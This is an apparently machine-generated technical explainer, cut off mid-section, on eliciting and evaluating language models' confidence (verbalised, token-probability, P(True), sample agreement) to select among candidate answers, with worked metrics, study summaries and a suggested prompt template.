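# Using a language model's stated confidence to choose its final answer

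## What it means to choose an answer by stated confidence

Language models can report how likely their answers are to be right, and software can use those reports to choose which of several answers to give the user. Suppose someone asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The model answers 1932 from memory, then answers 1923 based on a web page fetched by a search tool. The answer from memory is correct here, but for a question about last month's election, the page would usually be more reliable.

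*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this kind of conflict by pairing each question with one correct and one incorrect document. The models relied too heavily on the document, whether or not it was accurate. The *internal answer* is the one a model gives from memory alone, and the *context answer* is the one a document supports, whether true or false.

The bridge question has two candidate answers from two sources. In the other common setting, one model produces all the candidates. A program asks the model the same question five times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and gets 1932, 1932, 1923, 1932 and 1930. The usual practice, called self-consistency, is to return the most frequent answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weighted each sample's vote by the model's confidence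 in it.

Choosing between an answer from a model's memory and one from a document means comparing confidence in two kinds of evidence, and 80% for one may not mean the same as 80% for the other. When the candidate answers are all samples from a single model, their confidences share a scale, but a wrong answer can appear so often that no sensible weighting would select the right one.

The system also needs a way to turn confidence into a decision. In *rule-based selection*, a fixed rule outside the model chooses the answer. For example, the rule might return 1932 if the model's confidence in it exceeds 50%, and 1923 otherwise. In *self-guided selection*, the model sees the candidates and the document, along with a warning that the document may be wrong, and reasons to a final answer itself. Huang and colleagues tested three models that are now old, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did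 better with self-guided selection, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B did better with rule-based selection.

### Three confidence signals

The simplest signal is *verbalised confidence*, the confidence a model states in its output. It can be a percentage, a label such as "medium", or a yes or no when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Any model that produces text can supply it with little extra computation. Taubenfeld and colleagues added a rating request after each finished answer. The request took about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reply took one, while a typical answer with its reasoning takes hundreds. However, the rating is also generated text, and nothing ensures that it tracks accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than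 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage, a pattern called *saturation*.

*Token-probability confidence* is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in its answer, rather than from the confidence it states. A common score is their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. However, they reflect the model's certainty about wording as well as about fact. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, pointed out that when a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability even if the model strongly favours the claim itself.

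*P(True)* avoids the paraphrase problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question with a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and read off the probability of "True". This takes one short extra prompt. The probability also distinguishes a model that puts 55% on "True" from one that puts 99% on it, although both would usually write the same word.

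Both token-based scores need access to the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. Programs normally receive these as log probabilities, which Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models has listed as unsupported. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the matching error message for the GPT-5 series. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Two forum posts are weak evidence about any provider's policy, and newer models have come out since, so a developer has to test the specific model they are using. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities directly.

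The third signal, *sample agreement*, needs only text. The program draws K answers and computes the share that match the candidate. In the bridge example, 1932 scores three out of five, or 60%. The program must generate K full answers where one would otherwise do, which takes a lot of compute when the chains of reasoning are long. A small sample also gives a coarse score, since five answers allow only steps of 20 percentage points. For free-form answers, the program needs a way to recognise that "1932" and "in the year 1932" match. Developers also may not be able to control how varied the samples are, because the same Microsoft list includes temperature, the setting that governs randomness.

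### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. About 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. In an invented example, three models give the same ten answers, six of them correct, but report their confidence differently.

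| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in five answers (four correct) | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence in three answers (two correct) | 70% | 60% | 97% |
| Confidence in two answers (none correct) | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

To compute *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers. For Model A, the gaps are 10, 3.3 and 40 points, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its ECE is 0.14. A perfect score is zero. Some researchers use bins of equal width, and others use bins with equal numbers of answers.

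*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Model A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 19 of them, including the half counts for ties, so its AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Random ranking would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

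The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating correct answers from wrong ones (the *resolution*), plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are overall. For Model A, this gives 0.037 − 0.093 + 0.240 = 0.184.

Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing an answer, because it gives every candidate the same score. Model C is very overconfident but ranks the answers exactly as Model A does. Which fault matters depends on the rule used to choose. "Return the internal answer if its confidence exceeds 50%" fails with Model C, because every answer's confidence exceeds 50%. "Return the candidate with the higher confidence" uses only the ranking, but the ranking has to hold between answers to the same question,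 which an AUROC computed across many questions does not establish. In practice, saturation is often worse than in Model C. A model that states 95% every time, for example, does not rank the answers at all.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a case close to Model B. It compares confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalised confidence, given as one of five labels and then calibrated, had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten samples had a worse ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The calibrated verbal scores had stayed close to the overall accuracy rate. Someone choosing by ECE alone would have picked verbalised confidence, even though it separated right answers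 from wrong ones less well.

### Early research, 2022 and 2023

Before 2022, researchers mostly took confidence from token probabilities. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, labelling each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, and then tested it on different arithmetic, where the skill carried over only in part. On questions with several correct answers, the verbalised confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220, against 0.374 for the answer's token probability and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than a constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104).

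The same year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was near 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and self-evaluation improved with model size in almost every test. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

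Both projects needed fine-tuning, worked examples or access to probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) simply asked chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to state their confidence. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.068, against 0.140 for what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078.

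In that comparison, many of the models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten answers and counting how often the most common one came up. For those models, the signal that lost to verbalised confidence was therefore sample agreement. It was worse mostly in calibration. On a measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, the two signals nearly tied on TriviaQA and on science questions, and verbalised confidence was clearly ahead only on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

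Later in 2023, Xiong, Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Tian and colleagues. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that their accuracy was much lower. When the models were simply asked for their confidence, average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3, barely above chance, to 0.63 for GPT-4. Over five datasets, agreement among samples had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 and 0.66 for two more elaborate ways of asking. Most of that advantage came from grade-school arithmetic, where agreement scored 0.93. On StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning, the methods scored almost the same. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict, because Tian and colleagues used short factual questions. A model repeats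 a false belief each time it answers, so agreement doesn't expose the error as it does in arithmetic, where separate attempts go wrong in different ways.

Studies of actual token probabilities have also disagreed about whether they are a better guide than stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, tested four models of that period on factual questions. A cut-off on token probability correctly sorted 66% to 73% of answers into right and wrong, against 45% to 63% for the model's own "certain" or "uncertain", but the researchers had to tune the cut-off on questions from the same dataset. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, traced part of the disagreement to a detail that papers often omit, the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its probability. They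 kept the answers and the stated confidences fixed and changed only that text. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so which signal was better depended on the preceding text.

Agreement also looks less reliable on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) pooled runs from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding also compared agreement, verbalised confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. Their rank correlations with correctness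 were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19 respectively, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was best.

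## How to ask a model for its confidence

Changing how a prompt asks for confidence can move the reported figure by tens of percentage points while the answer stays the same. A developer has to decide when to ask, how to present the answer, what kind of reply to request, and whether to ask about one answer or several.

### In the same call or a later one

Requesting the answer and its probability in one prompt uses the least compute: "What year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Give the year, then the probability from 0 to 1 that it is right." A program can also get the answer first and then send a new request: "Question: what year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Proposed answer: 1932. How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that this is correct?" The second request adds a call, though the reply is only a few tokens long. This method also works for answers the model did not write, such as those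 taken from a document.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. On its measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, a right answer with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer scores about −0.19 at 50% confidence and −3.6 at 99%, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average.

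Asking in a later call raised GPT-4o mini's average from −3.86 to −0.94 and Llama 3.3 70B's from −2.97 to −2.05. It made little difference for GPT-oss-120B and Phi-4 and made Grok-3 Mini slightly worse. Accuracy and the ranking of answers barely changed. A later call can therefore reduce extreme overconfidence, but this test gives little reason to expect it to make right answers easier to pick out. The later prompt also told the model to act as an expert evaluator of a proposed answer, so timing was not the only difference.

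### Whose answer it is

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on whose message contains it. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For each question, they put each of the four options once in an assistant message and once in a user message, and asked the model each time how confident it was in that option.

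Across six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, confidence was higher and calibration was worse when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average increase in confidence was 18 percentage points when the prompt asked for a percentage, 27 points when it asked for a label, and 16 points for P(True). The increase varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. In GPT-5.2, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for labels. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would produce the opposite effect.

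The researchers recommend putting the model's answer in a user message before asking how confident it is in that answer. This is easy but does not remove all the overconfidence. When they measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by about 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added fewer than 3.

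The framing matters more when a program presents the candidate answers differently, because an equal shift in confidence for every candidate doesn't change their ranking. Suppose the program leaves 1932, the model's answer from memory, in the assistant message where the model wrote it, and pastes 1923 into a user message with the web page. The model may then state 10 or 20 points more confidence in 1932 for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Putting both answers in a user message avoids this.

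### A number, a label or a yes/no

You can ask a model for a number ("Give a probability from 0 to 100"), a label ("Choose one: very low, low, medium, high, very high") or a true/false judgement ("Is this answer correct? Reply true or false"). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared all three. They converted seven labels to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and for the true/false judgement they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true". For the six instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.61 for percentages, 0.50 for labels and 0.29 for P(True). The errors are large partly because the models rated all four options, three of which were wrong, so generally high confidence greatly increased the error.

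P(True) did best, but it requires token probabilities. Without them, you only have the model's written "true" or "false", and two candidates can both get "true". A written verdict is therefore better for rejecting bad answers than for picking the best one.

If the prompt asks for a number, the scale matters too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four large open-weight models on academic knowledge, grade-school arithmetic and common misconceptions. On a scale of 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most frequent values in 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

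Dai and Wang then varied the scale, adding Llama-3-8B as a seventh model. They measured discrimination with meta-d′, which compares how often right and wrong answers get confidence above a cut-off such as 0.9. If H is the share of right answers above the cut-off and F is the share of wrong ones, then meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, if 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off, meta-d′ is about 1.

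All seven models had a higher meta-d′ with a scale of 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100, but the gains were small, between 0.03 and 0.12 on starting values of 1.2 to 1.8. ECE also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models. A scale of 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. Unusual ranges also did badly. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top, and on a scale of 3 to 38, up to 21% of replies fell outside the range.

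The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale is provisional for two reasons. First, meta-d′ depends on a single cut-off of 0.9, and few values on coarse scales exceed it: only 19 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 20, and only 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. Part of the difference may therefore come from where the values each model gives most often fall. Second, some of the reported accuracies are surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the grade-school arithmetic problems right, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 75% for GPT-oss-120B on AIME, a far harder mathematics competition. Still, the scale is easy to change, and developers can test both scales on their own questions.

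### One answer or several

When a model rates answers one at a time, its ratings may be inconsistent. In the MMLU experiment, only one of the four options could be right, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

One remedy is a top-k prompt, which asks for a fixed number of answers: "Give your three most likely answers, with a probability for each." Wu and colleagues asked for three answers and required the probabilities to add up to 1. This prompt gave all five models their best Behavioral Alignment Score, raising Llama 3.3 70B from −2.97 to −0.25 and Phi-4 from −3.63 to −0.61. It needed only one call, and again accuracy and ranking hardly changed.

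Some of that improvement is arithmetic, because the three probabilities must add up to 1 and any probability given to the second and third answers has to come from the first. This rule also prevents the model from reporting that all three answers are probably wrong. Its highest probability can't be below one third, yet GPT-4o mini answered only 9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when asked directly.

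A distribution prompt solves this by covering every possible answer: "List the plausible answers with a probability for each, and include 'none of the above', so that the total is 100%." *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares this with a single-confidence prompt and a top-2 prompt. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on up to 1,000 questions per dataset. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.

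| Dataset | AUROC: single | AUROC: top 2 | AUROC: distribution | ECE: single | ECE: top 2 | ECE: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.679 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| MedXpertQA (harder medical exams) | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| HotpotQA (open-ended, several facts) | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
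| MedCaseReasoning (open-ended diagnosis) | 0.629 | 0.654 | 0.663 | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 |

The distribution gave the best discrimination on every dataset except MedQA, the easiest, where it was close behind the top-2 prompt. With DeepSeek-V3, it was best on all five. The much smaller Qwen3-4B gained mainly in calibration. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.091, while its AUROC rose only from 0.764 to 0.773. Accuracy changed little. The models wrote more tokens for a distribution than for the other formats.

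Wu and colleagues' top-3 prompt made almost no difference to ranking, while Wang and colleagues often found that considering alternatives helped. The difference may come from the kinds of questions they used. A model can rule out a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with others, but listing more dates doesn't help if it never learned the right one. Both experiments scored only the model's top answer, so neither tested the accuracy of the probabilities it gave its second and third answers, which a program choosing between candidates also relies on.

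### Reasoning before the rating

A prompt can ask for a number straight away, or first tell the model to "Consider the evidence for and against each answer." Wang and colleagues had the models reason first in all three formats, so their results do not show how much the reasoning contributed. They also tried a longer prompt with more detailed guidance, and concluded that the benefit came from asking for a distribution rather than from the extra detail. Dai and Wang did not ask models to reason about confidence, so that such a request would not interfere with their test of scales.

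The support for including a short analysis therefore comes from its presence in the best-performing format, not from a direct comparison. A later section covers how long chains of reasoning affect confidence. With or without an analysis, the model should state its confidence after its answer. A number written before the answer can reflect how hard the question looks, but the model has not yet produced the answer it is supposed to rate.

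### Sensitivity to wording

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the style of the prompt changes, and change when the meaning of the answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods for both properties, including verbalised confidence, token-probability scores and separately trained classifiers. They used 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They measured robustness by using several prompts with the same meaning and calculating how much the confidence varied when the answer stayed the same. They measured sensitivity by sampling several answers to one prompt and checking whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases.

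Most methods were robust to rewording but did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings. This is a serious weakness when confidence is used to choose an answer, because the confidence has to change when the answer changes from 1932 to 1923. Robustness alone is also weak evidence of quality, since a model that reports 95% for every answer is perfectly robust.

A confidence method can score well on the usual measures without helping to choose between answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a method that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty. The method had a good ECE (0.01) and AUROC (0.83), even though it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence.

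Dai and Wang ran a smaller wording test with GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale made that separation slightly worse. With either change, the 0 to 20 scale kept its small advantage over the 0 to 100 scale. Minor rewording matters less than moving an answer from the assistant's message to the user's. These results suggest that developers should spend less time on wording and more on what the prompt asks the model to compare.

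### Rating an answer or choosing between two statements

Asking a small model for a number can work much worse than asking it to choose. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, studied questions whose options join two answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. One question asks where people see tiny bottles of shampoo when away from home, and one of its options is "hotels AND gym showers". Software split the options into single answers, such as "hotels", and obtained the model's confidence that each one fitted the question. A solver then picked the option that best matched those scores under the rules of logic. This is rule-based selection, and the researchers compared four ways of supplying the confidence:

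- *Paired multiple choice:* one prompt offers two statements, A (the answer fits) and B (it does not), and the program reads the probabilities of "A" and "B".
- *Independent true/false:* the program presents each statement in its own prompt and reads the probability of "True".
- *Sampling:* the program sends the paired prompt five times and counts how often the model picks A.
- *Verbalised confidence:* the program presents each statement in its own prompt and asks for a number from 0 to 10.

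When the statements had separate prompts, the program divided the score for "fits" by the sum of the two scores. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 for two Llama models on a commonsense test and a reading-comprehension test. Macro-F1 is very close to accuracy here. The last row shows the best result when the model chose an option directly, without the solver.

| Method | 8B, commonsense | 8B, reading | 70B, commonsense | 70B, reading |
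|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired multiple choice | 75.8 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| Independent true/false | 73.9 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| Sampling | 71.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Verbalised confidence | 53.5 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Model chooses directly | 48.3 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

With the 8B model, verbalised confidence scored 22 to 24 points below paired multiple choice and was barely better than using no solver. With the 70B model, the gap was only 3 to 5 points.

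Separate prompts may be part of the reason. A model can give 8 out of 10 to both "hotels fit" and "hotels do not fit". The score is then 8/(8 + 8) = 0.5, which doesn't help the solver choose between them. Small models that report high confidence in almost everything are especially likely to do this. The paired prompt makes the model prefer one statement. However, the true/false method also used separate prompts, and it lost only 2 to 5 points with the 8B model.

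The coarse scale does not explain much either, because sampling did well even though five samples allow only six possible scores. Chance may have played a larger role, since each verbalised score came from one response generated with some randomness, while sampling averaged five. The most likely remaining cause is that the 8B model can often tell which statement is right but cannot turn that judgement into a meaningful number. Junias and Pacheco did not test a prompt that shows both statements and asks for a probability for each, so we cannot fully separate the effect of pairing the statements from the effect of stating a number.

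When a small model's token probabilities aren't available, it is better to ask it for a choice several times than to ask how confident it is. Each reply is one letter, and sampling beat verbalised confidence by 18 to 19 points with the 8B model.

### A recommended default prompt

For choosing between candidate answers with a capable model, a reasonable default is to start a new conversation and send this as a user message:

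> Question: [question]
>
> Here are some proposed answers:
> A. [first candidate]
> B. [second candidate]
> C. None of the above
>
> Exactly one of these is correct. Briefly consider the evidence for each. Then, on the last line, give the probability that each is correct, using whole percentages that add up to 100.

The program should merge candidates that mean the same thing before filling in the list, or the model will split the probability between them. The reasons for the other parts are below.

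- A new conversation lets the program present an answer from memory and one from a document in the same way. It has a cost: Wu and colleagues got worse Behavioral Alignment Scores when models rated their three answers in a later call than when they did it in the same call. If all the candidates come from one model's memory, a single top-k call is cheaper and may work better.
- "Proposed answers" in a user message keeps the model from treating one candidate as its own, which raised confidence in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.
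- Listing the candidates together, with a fixed total, prevents the model from giving 90% to two answers that cannot both be right.
- "None of the above" lets the model give every candidate a low probability.
- The brief analysis follows the format that Wang and colleagues tested, although its separate benefit is unknown.
- Whole percentages on the last line are easy for a program to read. In a pilot by Dai and Wang, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges when the prompt did not ask for an integer.

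The program should also shuffle the candidates but keep "none of the above" last. Junias and Pacheco found that an 8B model's preference for particular positions could change with the prompt. On NEITHER/NOR questions in the commonsense test, adding three worked examples lowered the share of option A answers from 40% to 13%.

Nobody has tested this exact combination, so a developer should compare it with a simpler prompt on questions with known answers. If there is only one answer to rate, a whole number from 0 to 20 can replace the list. For a small model, the paired choice is a better starting point, with token probabilities if they are available and repeated samples if not.

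## Checking that the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that confidence can score well on the usual measures without helping a program choose between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones, and reports a confidence of 0.95 for every easy answer and 0.05 for every hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and if half the questions are easy, its AUROC is also 0.95. But when two answers to one question disagree, they have the same confidence, so the program has to guess between them.

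### Comparing answers to the same question

*Within-question discrimination* (WQD) leaves out comparisons between different questions. It pairs each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

WQD = (1/N) × Σ_q Σ_r Σ_w [c(r) > c(w)]

Here r stands for a right answer to question q, w for a wrong answer to the same question, and c for confidence. The bracket equals 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise. N is the total number of pairs.

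Suppose the model answers the Sydney Harbour Bridge question with 1932 three times, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, and also answers 1923 with 80% and 1930 with 60%. Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in four pairs, lower confidence in one (70% against 80%) and equal confidence in one (80% against 80%), so the formula gives 4/6, or 67%.

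As written, the formula gives no credit for ties, so a model that always reports 95% would score 0%. Counting each tie as half is more sensible, because a program that breaks ties at random will be right half the time. The bridge example then scores 4.5/6, or 75%, and the model that always reports 95% scores 50%. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe 50% as the chance level, so they probably counted ties this way.

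Questions whose candidates are all right or all wrong contribute no pairs. A question with one right and one wrong candidate, such as an answer from memory and one from a document, contributes one pair. On such questions, WQD with half credit for ties equals the accuracy of returning the more confident candidate.

### Which measure predicts a useful signal

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence signals in nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model produced 30 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning. The "samples saved" column of the table shows how many fewer samples a confidence-weighted vote needed than an ordinary vote of equal accuracy. The researchers rescaled each signal to fit the data before computing expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, both of which are better when lower.

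| Signal | WQD | Samples saved | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 46% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 31% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Yes/no self-rating | 52.2% | 10% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The yes/no rating had by far the best calibration but saved the fewest samples. Ranking the four signals by WQD gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved, while ranking them by ECE or the Brier score did not. Four signals are too few to prove much, since a random ordering would match one time in 24. A stronger reason to rely on WQD is that a vote on one question can only benefit from differences in confidence between the answers to that question.

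Even with P(True), the more confident answer was wrong in more than a third of the pairs. P(True)'s WQD averaged 68% on grade-school arithmetic, 64% on harder mathematics, 60% on academic questions and 57% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5 72B scored 53.5%, lower than Qwen2.5 3B's 56.3%.

An ordinary AUROC can hide a score's failure to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, because almost all its pairs compare answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) measured this in five reasoning models, using scores based on the probabilities of possible next tokens. On average, 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. One of the better scores had an overall AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.58 for pairs from the same question. The paper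 didn't test stated confidence, but the share of pairs that come from different questions is the same whichever score is used to rank the answers.

The score ranks questions by difficulty better than it ranks answers to the same question, partly because a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, and these two groups are easy to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, the score ranked questions less accurately, and the difference between the two kinds of ranking was no longer statistically clear.

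A high WQD does not guarantee a correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five responses, four of which share the same wrong answer. If the right response has a weight of 2 and each wrong one has a weight of 1, the weights rank the right response above every wrong one, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2. A developer therefore has to test both the confidence signal and the rule that uses it to choose the final answer.

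### Saturation

Many small models state nearly the same confidence for every answer, which leaves little basis for ranking the answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, after registering the predictions and analysis in advance. The models answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a percentage after each answer. Cacioli predicted that, on average, more than 60% of the readable replies would state at least 95% confidence. The actual average was 91.7%, with individual models ranging from 72% to 97%.

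Cacioli then applied a screening test that treats any confidence of 50% or more as high. In simplified form, a model fails if any of these is true:

- More than 95% of its replies are on the same side of the cut-off.
- At least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence.
- At least half of its right answers have low confidence.
- Its right answers have high confidence less often than its wrong ones.

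All seven models failed, and two of them never gave a confidence below 50%. Their AUROCs were still slightly above chance, from 0.53 to 0.68, because the few lower ratings carried some information. That information would rarely help a program choose between two candidates, since both would usually have the same rating.

Cacioli also tried ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, and the other two seldom gave a readable reply. The printed prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" without first asking them for an answer, which may explain these failures, so the result is weak evidence against labels. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it replied with a number, but in only 14% when it replied in words. A developer whose model gives saturated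 percentages can reasonably try asking for confidence in words, in a separate request after the model has answered.

The internal activity of such models may also contain useful information that their ratings don't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. This is a reason to try repairing saturation by training, which a later section covers.

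The result of the screening test depends strongly on the cut-off. The corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, November 2026) includes 33 models that stated their confidence as a percentage on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. With a cut-off of 50%, 24 of the 33 failed. With a cut-off of 90% or 95%, 28 or 29 passed. Cacioli also withdrew an earlier claim that the screen predicts how useful a signal will be in practice.

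Most models used mainly the top of the scale. The median model stated at least 90% confidence for 91% of its answers, yet the average AUROC was 0.70. A cut-off of 50% is useless with such a model, but the difference between 92% and 99% may still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Passing the screen isn't strong evidence that a model's confidence does this. Gemma 3 12B passed with a cut-off of 95%, although its AUROC was only 0.505. All these AUROCs compare answers across questions, so the models may be worse at separating answers to the same question.

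Large recent models can also give uninformative ratings. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The task may be far from anything a developer needs, but it shows that a capable model's confidence can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones on a particular kind of question.

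### Replies without a readable number

A program also needs to find the confidence in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how often this was possible with small instruction-tuned models. They asked each question in several formats, then sent the same follow-up request for a decimal between 0 and 1, so only the earlier part of the conversation changed.

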